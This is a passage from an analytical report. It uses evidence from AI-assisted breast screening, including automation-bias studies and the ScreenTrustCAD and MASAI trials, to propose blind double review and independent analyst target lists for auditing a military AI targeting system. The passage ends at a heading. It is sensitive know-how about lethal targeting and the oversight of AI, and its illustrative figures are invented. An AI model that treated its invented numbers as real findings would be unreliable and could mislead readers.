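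In a pilot study published in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers interpret a set of mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases.

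False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool. The readers found these cases hard in any event, and they did better with a wrong prompt than with none. The aided figure was 39 per cent for both kinds of AI error. Without the unaided round, the researchers might have concluded that missed cancers and false alarms misled readers equally. (The unaided round always came first, so some of the improvement could be practice.)

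If targeting analysts behave like these readers, which nobody has shown, they will be worse at noticing what the machine missed than at rejecting its false alarms. But false alarms can also mislead people, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for weak, bulging blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63 per cent of the time both with and without the AI.

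Seeing the AI's answer can also make people more confident without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. They changed their ratings for mixed reasons, including, in some cases, that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A reviewer's stated confidence in a target could likewise rise without new evidence.

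Small experiments are a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a clinic. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, after the Food and Drug Administration cleared it in the late 1990s. Early reader studies had suggested that it improved accuracy, but large-scale data from routine practice showed no improvement. A 2007 study in the New England Journal of Medicine associated it with worse performance, as one of its authors recalled in a comment on cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. Researchers have had to run trials inside working programmes to learn how AI affects real screening.

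### An AI that reads in the background

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe the ScreenTrustCAD study in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. It ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's verdicts, and a commercial AI read it in the background. If any of the three flagged the examination, two radiologists held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman.

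Because each examination had three separate verdicts, the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the consensus discussion, and what happened to those women afterwards. Only the last row of this table describes what the hospital actually did. The researchers derived each of the other rows by leaving out the cases that only readers outside that row's combination had flagged.

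| Initial readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist working with the AI would have found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone would have found almost as many as the two radiologists, with about half the recalls.

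The hospital did not biopsy women whom nobody had flagged, so the researchers did not know the total number of cancers, $N$, and could not calculate anyone's sensitivity. They could still compare sensitivities. If one combination of readers finds $d_A$ cancers and another finds $d_B$ among the same women, their sensitivities are $d_A/N$ and $d_B/N$, and the unknown total cancels:

$$\frac{d_A/N}{d_B/N} = \frac{d_A}{d_B} = \frac{261}{250} \approx 1.04.$$

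For every case, ScreenTrustCAD recorded both the machine's assessment and the decision humans made without seeing it, which is $D_i(0)$ in the notation of the trial with judges. A targeting reserve built on blind double review would produce the same kind of record.

The record can also show how much each side adds. At least one radiologist and the AI both flagged 227 of the 269 cancers. The AI alone flagged 19, and only radiologists flagged the other 23. The AI therefore flagged 91 per cent of the cancers that a radiologist flagged. If it also flagged 91 per cent of those that both radiologists missed, which may not be true, there were about 21 such cancers, and all three readers missed only about two.

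That estimate is almost certainly too low. At the Dutch blinded group's rate of 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women, this many women would have about 83. If a fifth of those cancers had shown clear signs on the earlier mammogram, about 17 would have been visible. The comparison is rough, because the programmes differ and the consensus discussion may have dismissed some cancers that a reader had flagged. But it suggests that radiologists and the AI tend to miss the same difficult cases.

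### What happened when the readings were no longer blind

The radiologists in the consensus discussion could see everything, including the AI's score and its outline of each finding. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) used data on 54,991 women from the trial to examine how the radiologists treated flags from different sources.

The discussion led to a recall in 86 of 1,886 cases (4.6 per cent) when only the AI had flagged the examination, and in 263 of 1,858 (14.2 per cent) when only one radiologist had flagged it. Yet 19 of the 86 women recalled on the AI's flag had cancer (22 per cent), compared with nine of the 263 recalled on a radiologist's flag (3.4 per cent). Flags from two radiologists also led to recalls more often than flags from one radiologist and the AI (57 against 39 per cent), but a far smaller share of those recalls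 found cancer (2.5 against 25 per cent).

These figures can be interpreted in two ways. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) suggest that the consensus radiologists tended to dismiss flags raised only by the AI because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, some of the 1,800 women they did not recall may have had cancers that the AI had correctly found. But the radiologists may also have been good at separating the AI's few correct flags from its many false ones, perhaps with help from its scores. That too would lead to few recalls and a high share of cancers among the women recalled.

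The 22 per cent figure cannot settle the question because it covers only the women who were recalled, which is the selective labels problem again. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the investigators planned to count interval cancers among the women whose flags were dismissed in discussion. Other researchers suspect that consensus discussions make the AI look worse than it is, so *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) leaves the consensus stage out of its simulations.

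Either way, the consensus stage affects the earlier comparisons, because the number of cancers found depended on the discussion as well as on the independent first verdicts. The table's row for two radiologists is not a purely human result, since the AI's output was available when their flags were discussed. The row for the AI alone also depends on radiologists, who could learn what two colleagues had thought.

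### Radiologists who see the AI's score

Lång and colleagues describe how MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, tested assistance that readers could see. Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, and the readers saw every score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They were told to recall women in the highest 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

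In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, and the researchers never ran the software on those images. Second readers in both groups could see the first reader's decision, as is usual in that region.

Very little of the reading in the AI group was independent in the way a reserve requires. The software determined how many people read each examination, and they knew its assessment before they began. Screening in the AI group still performed well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women.

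| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had far less reading to do in the AI group. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3 per cent.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a sizeable fall or a modest rise. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant ($p = 0.031$).

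Sensitivity and interval cancers can tell different stories because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers screening finds. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from 2026, MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With interval cancers counted as the missed cases, sensitivity with AI was therefore

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

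Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall would be about 0.6. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within the follow-up period. Some might have turned up at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused trouble. The position paper is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

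A targeting system could produce the same ambiguity. If analysts with the machine find more targets than analysts without it, their measured sensitivity will be higher, even if the extra targets would never have mattered. A force would need to record how important each target is, as well as how many were found.

MASAI also does not establish which part of the procedure helped, because the AI group differed from the control group in its risk scores, its marks and its use of single reading. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, which may have changed how they read. The trial had no group in which radiologists worked blind alongside an AI, so it did not test whether showing them the output was better than hiding it.

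### What the group without AI made possible

If the region had given every woman AI-supported screening from April 2021, it would have recorded 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with no figure from the same period for comparison. Officials could have compared that rate with earlier years, but they would have had the same difficulty as the investigators in Somalia, because staff, equipment and the women screened change over time.

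The comparison meant more work for radiologists, who did 36,886 more readings in the control group than in the AI group among the first 80,033 women. It also meant that women in the control group had screening that turned out to be less sensitive, though nobody could have known that when the trial began.

MASAI therefore offers weak support for making every reviewer work blind. Radiologists who saw the AI's output found more cancers with a little over half as many readings, and an armed force might reasonably hope for a similar benefit from showing recommendations to its analysts. But we know about the benefit only because radiologists read half of the examinations without AI. A programme that adopts AI for everyone because of this result loses its means of checking whether the result still holds.

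The MASAI results may not apply to newer software, and the version used in the trial is no longer the newest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares it with a later one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers the two were almost equal, at 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. In a procedure like MASAI's, the top score determines who gets a second reader, so an update also changes the human part of the process. The newer version may well be better, but the 2026 trial results do not measure its performance.

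A programme can keep checking the AI without denying anyone its benefit, for example by testing it against decisions that people have already made. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five English National Health Service screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1 per cent, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Both sensitivities are much lower than those in the other studies, presumably because such a long follow-up also counts cancers found at the next three-yearly screening. An armed force could use its old target files in a similar way if analysts had completed them before the software arrived and developers had not trained the software on them.

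Testing on archived images cannot establish how a system will behave on new ones, so the researchers also ran the software on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram because the new cases differed from the old ones. If they had tested only on the archive, the software would have gone into use with the wrong threshold.

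## How would blind double review of machine recommendations work?

Blind double review would apply the Stockholm hospital's arrangement, with first verdicts given before anyone sees the AI's, to a sample of a targeting system's nominations. The protocol described here is a construction from screening practice, data-protection guidance and writing on intelligence analysis. An office outside the targeting unit would run it in six steps:

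1. The office draws nominations at random and mixes them with sites that the machine did not nominate.
2. It removes the machine's scores, summaries and markings from one copy of each file.
3. A blind reviewer judges that copy. An ordinary reviewer judges the same case with the machine's output on the screen, as staff normally would.
4. Both write down their reasons, and the office seals the two verdicts.
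5. The office unseals them and compares them with the machine's answer.
6. An adjudicator settles the disagreements, and a random sample of the agreements, with further intelligence.

### Choosing the files

The draw has to be random because officers who pick the cases themselves may choose ones they doubt, which would overstate the error rate, or ones they are sure of, which would understate it. It also has to happen before anyone approves or rejects a nomination, so that the sample includes errors that ordinary review would catch.

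A random sample can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office can do this if it then adjusts its estimate of the error rate. Suppose that 40 of the 400 nominations in the earlier example have low confidence scores and 20 of those are wrong, while 60 of the other 360 are wrong. If the office takes all 40 and one in ten of the rest, it will have 76 files, of which about 26, or 34 per cent, are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all nominations. To correct the estimate, it must count each of the 36 high-confidence files ten times.

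A queue containing only nominations would reveal the machine's answer, and in the example a reviewer could be right 80 per cent of the time by approving everything unread. Mixing in other sites prevents this only if they look plausible, because a reviewer would soon learn to recognise them if they were all farmhouses. The office could take some from just below the system's cut-off for nomination and others at random from the same district. It could then tell reviewers that the queue contains both nominations and other sites, without giving the proportion.

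A reviewer who sees few real targets in the mix may stop looking carefully. EDPS describes a remedy from X-ray screening called Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator whether she caught them. An office could likewise plant a few files with known answers to check whether reviewers are paying attention. It would have to keep these files out of the live target database, because a fictional weapons store at real coordinates could get someone killed.

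### Removing the machine's answer

Blinding the reviewer means removing the machine's written summary and any outline it drew around a vehicle, as well as its confidence score. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on tutoring decisions, with or without an AI's suggestions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more wrong decisions than a control group without AI, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. When shown only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision about two-thirds of the time and online participants about three-quarters of the time.

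Adding an explanation to a recommendation can make human decisions worse. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation. A fluent paragraph on why the bakery is a weapons store may therefore mislead a reviewer more than the figure of 95 per cent.

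A reviewer might also defer to the machine without believing it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person for whom a mistake is more costly if she made it against the algorithm's advice, perhaps because overruling the algorithm triggers an audit. Their examples are judges and doctors, but the model carries over to targeting. Let $c_F$ be the cost of approving something that is not a lawful target, and $c_M$ the cost of rejecting a real one. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected cost will approve a nomination only if she thinks the probability that it is wrong is no more than

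$$\frac{c_M}{c_M + c_F}.$$

If rejecting a real target against the machine's advice costs her an additional $\Delta$, the limit becomes

$$\frac{c_M + \Delta}{c_M + \Delta + c_F}.$$

With invented costs of $c_F = 9$ and $c_M = 1$, she approves only when her doubt is 10 per cent or less. If $\Delta = 2$, she approves with doubts of up to 25 per cent. Her evidence and her opinion of it are unchanged, but she now approves nominations she would otherwise have stopped. The result is theoretical, and the law of war does not define the required certainty as a ratio of costs. Still, the result suggests that a force should not rate its blind reviewers by how often they agree with the machine, because that would give them a reason to guess the machine's answer.

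McLaughlin and Spiess propose a different way to withhold recommendations, in which the algorithm gives none when it is least certain. This might improve decisions, but it would be a poor test, because people could tell from the missing recommendation that the case was borderline, and the blind cases would all be hard ones.

### Evidence that the machine has already shaped

A file can reveal the machine's answer even after the office has removed every score and summary, a problem called leakage. In the simplest case, the system numbers its nominations in sequence, and a reviewer can tell from the file number that the machine nominated the site. More often the leak would be in the evidence, because the machine may have chosen the images, put the reports in order or caused someone to point a sensor at the site.

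Intelligence staff routinely use one source to direct another. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war), Voss (2025) gives the example of a signal that might come from a military radar, which leads a unit to collect images of the place. If a machine's nomination leads a unit to send a drone over the warehouse, the warehouse's file will contain hours of video, while the file on a site the machine ignored may contain a single satellite photograph. The reviewer can guess from the size of a file whether the machine nominated the site. The video also has a narrow field of view, and Voss warns that it can miss important things just outside the frame.

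The office can deal with leakage in two ways. The easier is to remove signs of the machine's involvement from its file, though this leaves the machine's selection of evidence intact. The other is to have someone who does not know whether the machine nominated the site rebuild the file from raw intelligence. That person receives only the site's coordinates and a date, and collects everything the force holds that meets a fixed rule, such as all records from within 300 metres over the 30 days before that date.

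If the system had left the photograph of the queue out of the bakery's folder and kept three images of delivery vans, a reviewer with the stripped file would see only the vans and might well agree that the building stores weapons. A reviewer with the rebuilt file would see the customers. Stripping the file tests whether the evidence the machine selected supports its conclusion, while rebuilding it also tests the selection.

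Stripping still has an advantage besides cost, because the blind and ordinary reviewers work from the same evidence. A difference between their verdicts is therefore easier to attribute to the machine's score and summary than it would be with a rebuilt file, where the evidence has changed too. An office could use both methods by assigning them to files at random. If blind reviewers rejected 12 per cent of nominations in stripped files and 20 per cent in rebuilt ones, the machine's choice of evidence might be making its nominations look stronger than they are. The raw material in rebuilt files might also be harder to read, so the office would need to check whether the additional rejections were correct.

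Rebuilding the file cannot undo the machine's influence on what the force collected, such as drone video taken because the machine nominated the site. If the office keeps the video, the blind reviewer can infer the nomination, but if the office removes it, she has less evidence than the machine's file contains, and a disagreement may mean only that she lacked the video. Flying drones over a sample of sites the machine did not nominate would solve the problem, but few commanders would spare the aircraft.

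A rebuilt file also doesn't help when the underlying records are wrong or thin. Voss notes that commanders rarely prioritize collecting information on civilian objects, so the records may contain little about civilian life. Before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia in 1999, none of the databases that staff used to verify the target listed the embassy at its correct location.

### Two sealed verdicts

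As in blinded screening, neither reviewer should know the other's verdict. This matters more here because the ordinary reviewer has seen the machine's output, so a blind reviewer who learned that verdict would also learn something about the machine's answer.

Written reasons show whether two people who agree did so on separate grounds or both relied on the same old database entry. Voss lists the American intelligence community's standards for analysis, which require analysts to separate information from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Reviewers could do the same on a form, including giving the most plausible innocent explanation of the evidence. In August 2021 an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff mistook an aid worker for a member of Islamic State about to launch a suicide attack. The Air Force inspector general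 named confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, as one of the causes.

The form should ask for a probability as a number. Under the American standards, "likely" can mean as little as 55 per cent, which Voss suspects would surprise some commanders. The form should also allow the answer "cannot tell". According to Voss, analysts tend to either completely accept or completely reject evidence of uncertain accuracy, and so become overconfident. A form with only "target" and "not a target" would encourage this.

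The office seals both verdicts with the time of entry so that nobody can revise one after learning the machine's answer. It should unseal each case as soon as both verdicts are in, rather than at the end of the study. EDPS criticises sampling because reviewers often look at decisions only after the harm has occurred. If a blind reviewer thinks a site awaiting attack is a bakery, the commander needs to know before the attack. Voss quotes the 1987 commentary on the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, under which those who plan an attack must seek more information even if they have only slight doubt.

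A force must also decide whether the same analysts may review cases both with and without the machine's recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes a model in which judges become more likely to follow an algorithm when a larger share of their cases comes with its recommendation. If analysts behave this way, hiding the recommendation in half of their cases would make them less reliant on it in the other half. The force would then underestimate the machine's influence on analysts who always see its recommendations. Separate teams would avoid this problem, but the office would need to assign people to them at random because one team might otherwise be better at the job.

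### Settling disagreements and checking agreements

An adjudicator who reads the same file as the two reviewers only adds a third opinion. Voss recommends verifying a target with a kind of intelligence the unit does not already have. If a nomination depends on images, which cannot show the inside of a building, the adjudicator might ask for intercepted communications or a report from a human source. The office should present the arguments for and against the target without saying which came from the machine, because the adjudicator may otherwise favour one side, as the radiologists in Stockholm perhaps did.

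The adjudicator should record separately what the object was and whether the original file contained enough to establish it. An American general reviewed a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, using information the ground commander had lacked, and concluded that the commander had relied on inaccurate data "through no fault of his own". A reviewer who approves a target on evidence like that has not been careless, but the case still counts as a false nomination if the object was not a lawful target.

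Some cases will stay unresolved because forces never have enough sensors to meet every request. The office can account for these cases by reporting the error rate as a range. If adjudicators confirm 56 errors among 400 nominations and cannot settle another 12 cases, there are between 56 and 68 errors, a rate of 14 to 17 per cent.

Suppose that blind reviewers judge all 400 nominations in the earlier example, of which 320 were right and 80 wrong, and that adjudicators can settle every case they receive. For simplicity, assume that the blind reviewers reject every nomination the ordinary reviewers rejected, and some others.

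| Blind reviewers' verdict | Real targets | Not lawful targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Approved | 288 | 16 | 304 |

Before adjudication, the office knows only the totals. If it adjudicates the 96 rejections, it will find 64 errors and may report an error rate of 16 per cent (64 out of 400). The true rate is 20 per cent, because another 16 errors are among the 304 files on which the machine and both reviewers agreed.

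Sixteen per cent is still a much better estimate than the office could have got from ordinary review. Adjudicating the ordinary reviewers' 36 rejections would have found only 20 errors, or 5 per cent. But the blind reviewers wrongly rejected twice as many real targets, 32 against 16, so a commander might not want them to make the final decisions.

To find the remaining errors, the office has to adjudicate some of the agreed cases too. It need not do them all. Let $N$ be the number of nominations, $R$ the errors found among the rejections, $A$ the number of agreed cases, $s$ the number of those that the office samples at random, and $k$ the errors it finds in the sample. The estimated error rate is

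$$\frac{R + \frac{A}{s}k}{N}.$$

If the office samples 76 of the 304 agreed cases, it can expect to find about four errors. Each represents four errors among the 304, so the estimate is $(64 + 4 \times 4)/400$, or 20 per cent. By chance it might find two or six, which would give 18 or 22 per cent. A smaller sample would make the estimate less certain.

Staff will be tempted to skip this step because the agreed cases look settled. But a bad record or a successful enemy deception may have misled everyone in these cases, so the adjudicator especially needs a source that neither reviewer used.

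### Asking one analyst twice

Another method needs only one analyst. She judges the file without the machine's answer, records her verdict, then sees the answer and decides again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation and gave a final answer. The researchers measured reliance on the AI by comparing the two answers.

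Applying the method to the 400 nominations would show how often analysts abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the machine's answer. If they rejected 64 of the wrong nominations at first and only 30 afterward, they would have abandoned 34 correct rejections. EDPS suggests recording a prior decision to help detect automation bias, though only for tasks that are not time-sensitive.

The analyst's first verdict can serve as a blind review if the office prepares the file the same way, with other sites mixed in. Asking the same person twice does not remove leakage. The analyst also knows she will soon see the machine's answer and be able to change her verdict, so she may put less effort into the first one.

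The second verdict is a weaker substitute for ordinary review because someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas most staff see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. *First Impressions* (2026) found in an experiment that AI summaries affected people's ratings more when they came before user reviews than after them, while the user reviews had the same effect in either position. If targeting analysts respond in the same way, asking for their own verdict first will protect their judgment but make the machine's usual influence look smaller than it is.

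Giving their own opinion first has not clearly improved doctors' decisions. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians working through diagnostic cases with conventional resources alone scored 75 per cent on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.22$). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher ($p = 0.026$).

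In that trial the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so clinicians had good reason to follow it. A poorer system might have lowered the scores of the group that saw its answer before giving their own. The result is an argument against requiring everyone to give a verdict before seeing the AI's answer as a way to improve decisions, but it does not weaken the case for doing so in a test, where the purpose is to obtain a judgment that the machine has not influenced.

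A force with few analysts could use the one-person method for slower cases and keep full double review for a random sample. Two people would then separately review some cases of the same kind, and the force could check how much the second verdicts of analysts asked twice differ from verdicts in ordinary review.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law already requires two people to check some machine identifications. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Recital 17* explains that the rule does not cover software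 that only confirms someone's claimed identity, for example to unlock a phone.

The Act requires the two people to check the system's match separately, but not to work without seeing the match or each other's conclusions. Under *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be sufficient for the system's logs to record the separate checks automatically. Two officers could therefore look at the same match one after the other, both knowing that the software had found it.

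The rule also covers only the identifications the system makes, so it would not reveal people the system failed to recognise. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the civilian uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

The Act does not cover armed forces when they use AI for military purposes. Verfassungsblog quotes Article 2(3), which excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification. For civilian users, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including this one, were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a 2026 amendment postponed them.

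Article 14(5) is therefore a precedent for having a second person check a machine, but not for hiding the machine's answer from that person. An organisation that wanted to measure its system's errors could, at little extra cost, have one of the two checkers judge a mixed set of faces before seeing the match, and keep both verdicts in the log it already needs.

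## What can analysts and red cells find by developing targets without the machine?

Blind double review tests the machine's nominations, so it can catch a missed target only if a site the machine passed over happens to be in the queue. In the earlier example, where the machine missed 180 of 500 real targets, reviewers would never see most of the 180. To find them, people have to search an area without the machine's list. Analysts can do this by making their own nominations. A red cell can also develop targets from the beginning, or try to show that a proposed target is really civilian.

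### How analysts would build a list

In this hypothetical procedure, an office outside the targeting unit randomly picks a district and a 30-day period from those the machine covers. It copies the intelligence the force held at the end of the period, including satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and informant reports. It removes the machine's nominations and alerts from the copy, and any database entries that began as machine nominations. It then gives the copy to analysts who have not worked on the district and asks them which objects in the district are military objectives.

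An analyst might start with an intercepted call about a delivery of rockets. She looks for lorries in that evening's drone video, follows them to three buildings and checks each building against older images and informants' reports. She drops one because children go in and out of it every morning, and she nominates the other two. For each nomination she fills in the same kind of form that a blind reviewer uses. She also logs the places she searched and the candidates she dropped, so that others can tell whether she found nothing in an area or never searched it.

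The machine produces a list for the same district and period, and the office seals it until the analysts have finished. If the machine works from the same copied material as the analysts and misses a real target that they find, the software has failed. If it works from its usual feeds, the cause may be missing data, such as an informant's report that nobody entered into the system. A commander would want to know about both problems, so the office might run the machine once on each set of data.

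The office then has to decide which entries on the two lists refer to the same object. This is simple for a bridge, but harder when the machine nominates one building and the analysts nominate the compound around it, or when a mobile launcher appears on one list at a farm and on the other in a wood two days later. The office should settle its matching rule before it opens either list, because a looser rule makes the machine look better.

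### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that in the district from the earlier example, the machine nominates 400 objects, of which 320 are real targets, and the analysts nominate 220, of which 200 are real. Adjudicators then use further intelligence to determine what every object on either list was.

| | Objects | Real targets | Not lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 132 | 128 | 4 |
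| On the machine's list only | 268 | 192 | 76 |
| On the analysts' list only | 88 | 72 | 16 |
| On neither list | unknown | 108 (estimated) | unknown |

Nearly all the objects that appear on both lists are real targets. The four that are not are worth studying, because an out-of-date record may have misled both the analysts and the machine.

The objects that are only on the machine's list include 192 real targets that the analysts missed, perhaps because software can get through far more video than people can. They also include 76 of the machine's 80 false nominations. Nobody can tell the real targets from the false nominations before adjudication, so the office should not count an object's absence from the analysts' list against it. The analysts may have rejected the object, or they may never have reached it. Their log of dropped candidates helps to show which happened.

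A unit that relied on the machine would have missed the 72 real targets that only the analysts found. Developers can look for what these targets have in common. If 50 of them were under roofs and the machine works mostly from overhead images, it most likely missed those 50 because the roofs hid them. The analysts also made 16 errors that the machine did not make, and the office should report those too.

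Nobody has examined the targets on neither list, so the office can only estimate their number.

### Estimating the targets that nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they cannot see them all. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 50 and find marks on ten. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, about a fifth of all the fish in the lake probably do too, so the lake holds about 500.

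The same reasoning works with two lists of targets. Let $M$ be the number of confirmed targets on the machine's list, $A$ the number on the analysts' list and $B$ the number on both. The machine's estimated sensitivity is the share of the analysts' targets that it also found:

$$\frac{B}{A} = \frac{128}{200} = 64\%.$$

If the machine's 320 targets are 64 per cent of the total, the total is

$$\frac{M \times A}{B} = \frac{320 \times 200}{128} = 500.$$

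The two lists together contain 392 different real targets, which leaves 108 on neither list. The calculation also gives the analysts' sensitivity, 128 out of 320, or 40 per cent. Although the analysts in this example are much worse than the machine at finding targets, they can still measure how many it misses.

If the office wants only the machine's sensitivity, it can adjudicate the analysts' 220 objects and skip the 268 that are on the machine's list alone. It should still adjudicate the 220, because some of the objects that the machine left out were not real targets. The machine listed 132 of the 220, so treating them all as real would put its sensitivity at 60 per cent and count those correct omissions as misses.

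### When both lists favour easy targets

The analysts do not have to find many targets, but the estimate depends on their being about as likely to find a target the machine missed as one it found. This will often be untrue, because both the analysts and the machine will find a tank in an open field more easily than a workshop in a cellar.

In the next table, half of the 500 targets are easy and half are hard. The machine finds 96 per cent of the easy targets and 32 per cent of the hard ones. The analysts find 60 per cent of the easy targets and 20 per cent of the hard ones.

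| | Real targets | Found by the machine | Found by the analysts | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 250 | 240 | 150 | 144 |
| Hard | 250 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| All | 500 | 320 | 200 | 160 |

The machine and the analysts each find as many targets as before, but now 160 are on both lists instead of 128. The machine's estimated sensitivity rises to 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, and the estimated total falls to $320 \times 200 / 160$, or 400. The office would conclude that only 40 targets remained undiscovered when the true number was 140.

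If the office knows which targets are easy and which are hard, it can correct the error by calculating each group separately. For the easy targets it gets a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a total of $240 \times 150 / 144$, or 250. For the hard ones it gets 32 per cent and $80 \times 50 / 16$, also 250. Together these give the right total of 500 and the right sensitivity of 64 per cent. The separate figures are also more useful to a commander than the average. But the office can only sort targets by features it records for every object, such as whether it was in the open or under a roof. If targets were hard to find for some other reason, such as an enemy unit's radio silence, the office would still overestimate the machine's sensitivity.

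The office can also underestimate the machine's sensitivity and overestimate the total number of targets. A machine that works mainly from images and analysts who work mainly from informants may find quite different targets. If only 100 were on both lists, the office would estimate the machine's sensitivity at 50 per cent and the total at 640. It would get the same figures if 128 targets were on both lists but an overly strict matching rule missed 28 of them.

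A third list can expose these problems if it comes from different sources. Some missed targets reveal themselves later, for example when a hidden launcher fires or when troops capture the district and search its cellars. They are the nearest thing in targeting to an interval cancer. If troops found 100 targets and 64 of them were on the machine's list, an office that had estimated 80 per cent would have reason to think that its analysts had mostly found the easy ones. (Targets that reveal themselves may be unusual too, since a launcher that fires is probably not the best hidden.)

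Military records of civilian casualties show how much a second list can add. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, cite a Joint Staff review covering 2015 to 2017, in which reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified. A capture-recapture estimate would also need the number of casualties that both the military and the outside groups had recorded independently. But the percentage suggests that the most useful second list comes from people with different information. McNerney and colleagues explain that harm to civilians is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly after strikes on buildings, and that military intelligence concentrates on the enemy.

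### Three objections

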